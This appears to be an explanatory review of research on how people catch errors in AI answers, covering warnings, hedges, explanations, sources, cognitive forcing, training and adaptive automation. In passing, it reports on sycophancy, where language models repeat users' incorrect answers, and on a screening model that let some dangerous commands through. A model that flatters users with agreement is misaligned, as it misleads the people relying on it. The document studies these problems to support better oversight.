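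Scientific reviewers face a similar overload. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of careful work, but it no longer helps them decide which manuscripts to check more closely. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how many such manuscripts reviewers receive. Checking is probably hardest for mathematical manuscripts, since one false step can ruin a proof and only a few specialists may be able to find it.

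### Checks that don't depend on the user's judgement

Computers can do some of the checking, but each kind of check settles only part of the question of whether an answer is right.

An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing shows only that the program gives the expected result for that input. A program that splits a restaurant bill might pass for two, three and four people but crash for zero. The expected result may also be wrong. If a model bases both the program and its tests on a wrong interpretation of the request, the program can pass and still not do what the user wanted.

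Proof checkers give a much stronger guarantee. A program such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, which would relieve referees of much of their work. But a proof checker cannot check whether the author stated the right theorem. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless formula may not mean what its author intended. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a valid proof of a worthless result. A specialist still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

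A second model can check things that have no formal definition, such as whether a command is dangerous. In Anthropic's study, a model that screens commands blocked 89.0% of the dangerous ones. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding their checks would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product and does not report how often the model blocked safe commands in this test (f in the formula). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

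A second model can also share the first one's blind spots. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans, so adding more AI reviewers brings in fewer new criticisms than adding people would. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, but someone still has to recognise the 18% that were wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI, where 53.9% of survey respondents found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

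Finally, a model can abstain, or decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right, but declines 12 of them, half of which it would have got wrong. It gets 84 of the other 88 right, or about 95%. Abstaining shows users which questions most need checking, though it doesn't guarantee the answers the model does give. Even the novice would gain by checking the model's best guesses on the 12 declined questions, since half of them would be wrong. The model was confident in its four remaining wrong answers, and users may be less likely to notice these errors because they are rarer.

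## Do warnings, confidence signals, explanations and sources help users catch errors?

Most chatbots already give every user some help with checking, such as a notice that the AI can make mistakes or a link to a web page. Warnings and expressions of doubt should help users notice when an answer needs checking. Explanations should help them judge whether the answer is right, and sources should do the same while saving them a search.

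Anything that makes people suspicious will lead them to reject more answers, both wrong and right. To be useful, an aid has to reduce overreliance more than it increases underreliance.

### Warnings

A standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" contains no information about the answer next to it. At most, it can remind users that they may need to check the answer and persuade some of them to do so.

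In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer and two other aids. Their 400 participants answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Good answers earned a small bonus. The researchers had made about half of the LSAT advice wrong, and the suggested bean counts ranged from far too low to far too high.

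One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a sentence asking them to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in pink or red. The fourth saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out for themselves. (This is a form of cognitive forcing, which the next section covers.)

The table below covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. It shows how often people switched to the AI's answer for the LSAT, and how often they moved towards the AI's number by any amount for the beans. Advice counts as "bad" if following it would not have improved the first answer, so "bad" advice includes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong.

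| Aid | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | Beans: followed good advice | Beans: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the LSAT, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often. The other two aids seem to have made people follow both kinds less, although the drops for good advice could be due to chance. In the bean task, leaving out the answer clearly reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, perhaps because many people didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

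The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak. Bo and colleagues measured success by dividing the first rate by the second, which gives 1.17 without an aid and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). But they made 36 such comparisons, and one or two would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. The study also used only two LSAT questions, none of the aids measurably changed people's final accuracy, and the disclaimer did not clearly help people choose which advice to follow on the bean task.

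If the disclaimer did help, it probably made participants reread the question and think harder. The researchers had asked them not to use outside help, so they could hardly have checked the advice against other sources. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which chatbot users seldom do. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it, and their participants saw it only four times.

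A warning icon had no clear effect in an experiment on health advice. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people ask a question of an AI health assistant that always gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to press and others could ignore. The rest had neither the icon nor the button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* reports that trust fell only among people who pressed the button (McVerry, 2026).

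Some AI companies now warn users less than they used to. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win users' trust. Such notices seem to do little, so it's unclear how much protection users have lost. When only some answers carry a disclaimer, users may also assume that the others are safe, a problem covered in a later section.

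### Confidence signals

Warnings would be more useful if they appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed to identify them, but their ordinary answers don't include it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. They defined the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across two experiments, 301 people each rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

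In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With GPT-3.5, the average gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

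People probably overestimate chatbots by less than this in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. The models are also old now. But the study gives good reason to think that a model can contain a usable signal of uncertainty that its users never see.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement,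 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had assigned the wording without regard to that confidence, so they kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. On these answers, people's confidence better matched how often the answers were correct, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a simulation based on selected data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

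Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not lead to better answers, however, because most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. People who answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the AI's response agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. In the formula from the previous section, the hedges may have raised d, the share of errors that people spotted, but r, their chance of then finding the right answer, stayed low.

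Hedges can help people give better answers when they can look things up. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Yazan and colleagues cite, reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Some participants also saw responses from an AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For two groups, half of these responses contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

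People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more answers right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. They may also have rejected some right answers out of extra suspicion, but these must have been fewer than the errors they avoided. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance.

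The researchers had added the hedges at random, so "I'm not sure" was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. People couldn't use the hedges to identify wrong answers, so the hedges must have helped by making people more cautious. Caution helped with an AI that was wrong half the time, but with one that was right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

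Small differences in wording can also greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a trivia experiment in which people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with the plain "I would answer it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, and according to Steyvers and colleagues the experiment did not use real model outputs. Still, a designer who treats "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as synonyms could unintentionally change users' behaviour. Microsoft includes first-person hedges among the techniques in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

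Highlighting uncertain words seems to work less well than hedging in plain language. Bo and colleagues coloured a word pink if the model gave it a probability below about 61%, and a stronger red below about 37%. But a word can have a low probability just because several synonyms would fit equally well, so the colours may mark harmless phrasing and miss a false claim. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and were not measurably better at deciding when to follow it.

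Users' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking, as in Fernandes and colleagues' studies. Bo and colleagues asked people how sure they were before and after seeing the AI's advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after poor reliance decisions (following bad advice or rejecting good advice) than after sound ones. When each group was analysed separately, this pattern was clear only in the group shown the highlighting. The disclaimer did better in one respect, because among people who saw it and followed the AI, those who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

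### Explanations

An explanation gives users something to evaluate besides the answer. However, a chatbot's explanation is usually an argument that the answer is right, and doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. It is also easy to get a model to produce an argument for a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by asking ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct.

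In the experiment, 308 people saw a fictional AI called Theta answer eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. The eight responses each person saw covered every combination of right or wrong answer, explanation or no explanation, and three links to sources or none. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

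The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two are calculated from them, assuming people would accept and reject answers at the same rates however accurate Theta was.

| Theta's response | People right when Theta was right | People right when Theta was wrong | Overall, if Theta is right 50% of the time | Overall, if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
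| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. A general warning would be expected to do the opposite. This is consistent with *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance but did not help people catch errors.

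Even so, explanations would do more good than harm with a reliable AI. If Theta were right 90% of the time, adding an explanation would raise people's accuracy from about 63% to 72%, because they would reject fewer right answers, although they would do best by copying every answer. Sources alone would work better than sources plus an explanation only if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time. The exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants' hunches would have led them to reject right answers unusually often.

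Explanations also seem to satisfy people's curiosity before they find an error. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it included an explanation. Follow-up questions might have exposed some of these mistakes.

An explanation can make an error easy to see by contradicting itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and still did so 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, though, and their wrong answers may have been easier to doubt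 for other reasons.

### Sources and evidence

In the same experiment, sources were better than explanations at reducing overreliance. When answers had no explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, while agreement with right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. The rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the links made people distrust all answers.

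Part of the improvement came even when people did not open a link. People clicked a source in only about 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click and 19.5% for those who had no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with, so the links probably did not cause the whole difference.

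Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had looked through the sources and found them real, relevant and generally accurate, so bad sources are unlikely to be the main reason for these errors. Some people may have missed the relevant passage or interpreted it in light of Theta's answer.

People probably check links more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 63.8% of the time. But in Pew's browsing data, people clicked on a source in about 1% of Google's AI summaries.

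Putting the evidence next to the answer can make sources easier to use. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system that judged whether claims from fact-checking websites were true. They could open two evidence documents in the same window with a click. All of them saw the system's certainty as a percentage, and some also saw an explanation of either its verdict or its uncertainty. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

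Participants rated the evidence the most useful information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when they had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the evidence. This is a problem for any optional aid, because the people most likely to overtrust the AI may be the least likely to open the evidence.

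Everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. The evidence may also have been popular partly because of the task. In early trials, people read the documents closely and paid little attention to the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added the time limit to make them consider the AI's verdict. Those early participants may have been behaving sensibly, since they had the documents and plenty of time and didn't need the AI to tell them whether the claim was true.

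Liao and Sundar's verification button made checking easier still, because users didn't have to find the relevant passage themselves. Nearly half of the people given the choice pressed it, and those who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims. But those who chose to press it may already have been suspicious. The assistant also never gave a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the button would help people trust correct information or only make them more sceptical.

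### Second opinions

A user can also look for errors by asking a second AI system the same questions. Suppose the first system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the second answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, and the first system will be wrong on about 8 of these. By checking only those 26 answers instead of all 100, the user would find about 8 of the first system's 10 errors.

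But the user still has to settle the disagreements. Someone who always sided with the second system would get 80 questions right, 10 fewer than if they had ignored it. The two systems may also make the same mistakes. If the second repeated seven of the first one's ten mistakes, the disagreements would reveal only the other three, and the user would feel surer of the seven shared wrong answers.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomised test in which people saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on political news headlines. The verdicts could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date and was not designed for fact-checking, but a better model would still mislead people who accept its verdict when it is wrong.

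### Easier checks and more convincing answers

Much of this evidence fits a distinction between aids that make an answer easier to check, such as a passage the user can compare with it, and aids that make it look more authoritative, such as a long explanation the user can't test. Conversational style belongs with the second kind. In Liao and Sundar's study, people found similar false health information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

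The same aid can help people reject wrong answers and also make them more confident, depending on how they use it. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer made people less likely to accept it, but it also raised their average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some presumably found good evidence, but many probably felt reassured by links they never opened.

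Evidence that is easy to consult can also mislead people who read it, in which case quicker checking only leads them to the wrong conclusion sooner. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up their correct answers when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. In Yazan and colleagues' search experiment, many web pages repeated the chatbot's mistakes.

Disclaimers and random hedges are a different kind of exception. They don't make answers easier to check, yet a hedge improved people's medical answers and a disclaimer may have improved their LSAT decisions. Both make an answer look less authoritative, which can help people who could find the right answer but would not otherwise have tried. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI, so doubt did not improve their answers.

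An aid is also more useful if it looks different beside a wrong answer than beside a right one. A standing disclaimer looks the same beside every answer, and a fluent explanation looks nearly the same. An accurate source supports a right answer and contradicts a wrong one, so it gives users a reason to treat them differently. A hedge does this only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong. Contradictions within an explanation would also be a useful signal, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment they appeared only in explanations of wrong answers. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight these contradictions, but nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained none.

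## Do forced reflection and training make users better checkers?

Many people ignore optional aids. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, for instance, most participants never opened a source. Designers can counter this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. Teachers can instead try to train people to think unprompted.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression before it becomes a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such steps improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand.

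They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it. To test whether forced reflection would help, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

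Each participant tried two versions of the interface. The simple versions showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The forcing versions added one of three steps:

- Answer first: people made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- Ask: the advice appeared only if people clicked a button.

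| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, with no measurable difference between the three steps. But people without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so forced reflection recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

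Forcing also made no measurable difference to accuracy over all the meals, so the gain when the AI was wrong probably came with a loss when it was right. If the averages in the table combine simply, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing when the AI was right, and 72% without it. This is a rough estimate, and the loss may not be real. If it is, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time.

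Participants disliked the forcing steps only mildly. On a five-point scale, they rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 without it. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but these differences could be due to chance. However, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses designs by user ratings may therefore drop the ones that help users catch the most errors.

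The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half of participants and from 3% to 6% in the other half. But the halves improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The researchers analysed the halves separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other.

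Bo and colleagues' test with a language model, described in the previous section, had a similar result. When the advice left out the final answer, people estimating the number of beans relied less on bad advice, but also less on good advice. Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice, as in Buçinca and colleagues' first forcing step. Even so, people with no other aid switched to bad advice on LSAT questions more than half the time.

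### Correcting people's view of themselves

A forcing step may make people compare the AI's answer with their own, but it doesn't show them how good their own answers usually are. *Knowing About Knowing*, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, found that people who overestimated themselves relied on the AI too little. The study also tested a tutorial that gave people the right answers to logical reasoning questions they had just attempted and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

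The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and got fewer answers right. The paper's abstract calls the tutorial highly effective for the first group, but its introduction describes the improvement in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant.

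The researchers suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought may have come to feel superior to the AI. If so, the tutorial mainly changed how much people relied on the AI, without showing them which of its answers were wrong.

Overconfidence in oneself can also lead to overreliance. Someone who has no answer of their own but overrates their ability to recognise a good one will accept bad advice.

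Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's confidence in each answer instead of their view of their overall ability. They measured calibration by grouping predictions by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

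ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in a group and N is the total. Suppose someone makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then makes ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the error is 10 points.

In one study, 241 people worked without AI to predict incomes from personal profiles. One group had to name features of the profile that might make their prediction wrong. A second group bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third group started with 20 extra predictions and got feedback on their calibration. All three groups predicted more accurately than a control group, but only the first and third were better calibrated. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than members of the first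 and third groups rated theirs. People who need this help may therefore see little reason to ask for it.

Ma and colleagues then gave 117 people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half had the feedback session first. Those people rejected correct advice less often than the others did, but did not accept wrong advice measurably less often. They also scored better both before and after seeing the advice, though the extra practice in the session may explain some of this.

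When people who had received the feedback disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer, their own or the AI's, was held with more confidence. This is reasonable, and it reduced their errors when the AI was confident and right or hesitant and wrong. But they made more errors than the other group when the AI's confidence was misleading. Chatbots often state wrong answers confidently, so calibrating the user's confidence but not the AI's could make users more likely to accept some of those answers.

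### AI-literacy training

Training about AI may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only make them more suspicious of both. Measuring their knowledge and trust can't show which has happened.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who played a language model in training with a control group of 133. The role-play group reported higher AI literacy, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it, perhaps because both groups learned about AI's limitations. The study was about persuasion, so it doesn't show whether either group got better at spotting wrong answers. Higher self-reported literacy is weak evidence of better checking, since people in Fernandes and colleagues' studies who rated their AI knowledge more highly overestimated their scores slightly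 more.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) comes closer to testing discrimination. It compared students who had attended a workshop with a control group on a science task. The students could accept or replace suggested prompts, and they had to judge whether the AI's responses were correct. Some of the suggested prompts left out details the AI needed. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of these, compared with 79.2% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group.

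The workshop therefore made students more careful about what they asked, with no clear sign that they also rejected more good prompts. Both groups judged the AI's responses more accurately when the prompt was well specified, and this difference was larger among students from the workshop. The larger difference could mean that the workshop made their judgements more accurate, as the paper concludes, or that it made them worse at judging responses to vague prompts.

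Training can also improve the advice itself. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) examines the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty people worked on ranking problems set in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on prompting, which was general for some and about sycophancy for others. Training made the AI less likely to repeat users' incorrect rankings, but their mistakes still influenced its advice. A user who asks for an independent answer may get a better one without becoming better at judging it.

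Teaching users where a particular AI fails may help more than general warnings. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, Chiang and colleagues found that people overrelied less on a model for unfamiliar kinds of data after a brief session on how a model's performance can vary with the data. Such teaching gives people a reason to distrust some answers more than others, but someone has to know the model's weak points well enough to explain them.

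It isn't clear how long any of these benefits last, and people can be misled even soon after training. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, who had taken a 20-hour course. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

### Keeping the skill that checking needs

People also need enough knowledge to check an answer, and they may never gain it if AI does their practice for them. In Bastani and colleagues' field experiment, described earlier, high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later did worse on their own than the control group. Students who used a tutor that gave hints and guiding questions instead of full answers did 127% better than the control group during practice and largely avoided the later loss, according to Koch.

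*Designing Against Deskilling* describes how students with the ordinary chatbot fell behind without realising it. In most of their practice conversations, they asked for a solution at least once. The tutor kept students from falling behind, but they did no better in the end than students who had practised without AI.

Bastani and colleagues measured whether students could solve problems, not whether they could spot wrong solutions, and someone can spot an error in a solution they couldn't have produced. But checking an answer in mathematics often means redoing part of the working, so the students who had learned less would probably have missed more errors too. They also didn't realize that they should be more careful.

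Withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and others can get round it by using another chatbot. *Designing Against Deskilling*, the August 2026 experiment with 704 people, tested whether feedback could keep people practising while they could still ask for answers. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. Those with an AI assistant got guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked for it.

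After each practice problem, some participants saw a short AI-written note that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. For others, a right answer earned ten points if they had requested no help or only guidance, and fewer points the more help they had requested, down to one point if they had asked for the complete answer. A fourth AI group had both the notes and this scoring.

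| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Right answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by about 50%. Both results narrowly passed the one-sided tests the researchers had chosen in advance. The 95% intervals for the odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, ran from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers. The points had no measurable effect on either outcome, although the chance to earn money made people more careful in experiments described earlier.

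About as many people asked for a complete answer at least once with feedback as with the AI alone, but the feedback seems to have kept this from becoming a habit. After asking for one answer, people also asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. Unlike in Buçinca and colleagues' study, the benefit did not appear to depend on how much people enjoyed thinking.

However, feedback did not measurably improve people's predictions of their scores, or how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment also didn't test whether people could catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers had tuned the assistant to give correct answers. Feedback may have preserved some of the skill people need for checking, at least on a test taken immediately afterwards, but it did not make them better at noticing when they needed to check.

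### Who decides when to think?

An optional prompt to reflect helps only people who use it, and people who feel no doubt have little reason to. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* analysed 500 conversations between university students and AI tools, most of which were designed to guide students through problems. When the tools were optional, students used them mainly around deadlines, with 59% of a semester's interactions falling in a single exam week. When AI was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions to get solutions. Few seem to have used the tools for the steady reflection their teachers had in mind.

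Compulsory steps largely avoid this problem. If everyone has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, even people who trust the AI completely will sometimes find that its answer differs from theirs, which may give them a reason to look again.

But having users answer first raises no doubt when they and the AI make the same mistake. Someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, and then sees the AI agree, will feel more certain. Ma and colleagues' exercise, which asks people to name reasons a prediction might be wrong, could help here because it doesn't depend on a disagreement. However, they tested it only on people working without AI, and it was the most mentally demanding of their three methods.

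People can also complete a compulsory step without thinking. They can look at their phones during a 30-second wait or type a guess to get to the AI's answer. Testers in Anthropic's study had to respond to Claude Code's permission requests, but few refused the dangerous command. A step that makes people write something specific to the answer, such as a reason it might be wrong, would be harder to complete without thinking.

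A compulsory step takes time on every answer, including the right ones. A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds 50 minutes. If the AI is right 95% of the time and forcing helped as much as it did with the meals, people would decide correctly on about one more of the five questions the AI got wrong. The net gain would be smaller if they also rejected some good advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective steps only on the small share of decisions where they are likely to improve the result. To do that, a system would have to predict when a particular user is about to accept a mistake.

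## How can a system adjust its warnings to what a user can judge?

To interrupt users only when they are about to accept a mistake, a system needs to know how likely its answer is to be wrong and how likely this user is to miss the error. It can't know either for certain, so it has to work with estimates and improve them over time. The full sequence has five steps:

1. Estimate the user's evaluative capacity in the domain of the question.
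2. Estimate the chance that the answer is wrong.
3. Choose an intervention, such as a warning, a delay, a question or nothing at all.
4. Observe what the user does with the answer.
5. Update the estimate of the user's capacity.

Suppose a tax lawyer asks a drafting tool for a clause in an employment contract. She missed most of the employment-law errors in earlier tests, and the model has low confidence in the clause, so the tool requires her to read the relevant statute before pasting the clause. If she had asked for a tax clause and the model's confidence had been just as low, the tool might only have marked the doubtful words.

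Many proposals cover only part of this sequence. Ibrahim and colleagues call for friction at critical decision points, and *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems will often need to gauge people's overtrust and counter it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a rule that shows users an explanation against the AI's answer only when their reported trust is above 8 out of 10. But a user's trust in an AI is different from their ability to judge its answers. A pharmacist who trusts a chatbot completely may still notice a wrong dose that a sceptical patient might miss.

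### Adaptive automation

Aviation researchers proposed something similar for cockpits, called adaptive automation. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) traces the proposal to work by Rouse in 1976. Fixed automation can leave pilots out of practice and unaware of what the aircraft is doing, so adaptive automation would shift tasks between the pilot and the computer as demands on the pilot changed. These shifts could depend on events in the mission, the pilot's workload, physiological signals or a model of the pilot's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their design guidelines rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, because there were few experiments.

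Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, distinguish adaptive automation from adaptable automation, in which the pilot chooses how much the machine does. They point out that making this choice is one more task for an overloaded pilot. A button for verifying a chatbot's answer is adaptable in this sense.

Early experiments found that adaptive automation helped people detect failures, but they didn't show that adapting to the individual was the reason. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people in a flight simulator watch an automated engine display while they did two other tasks. For the first 40 minutes, people detected few of the automation's failures. Then everyone in one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes, while in another group only those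 who had monitored the automation poorly did. Both groups detected more failures afterwards, so a period of manual work helped even when it was given to everyone regardless of performance.

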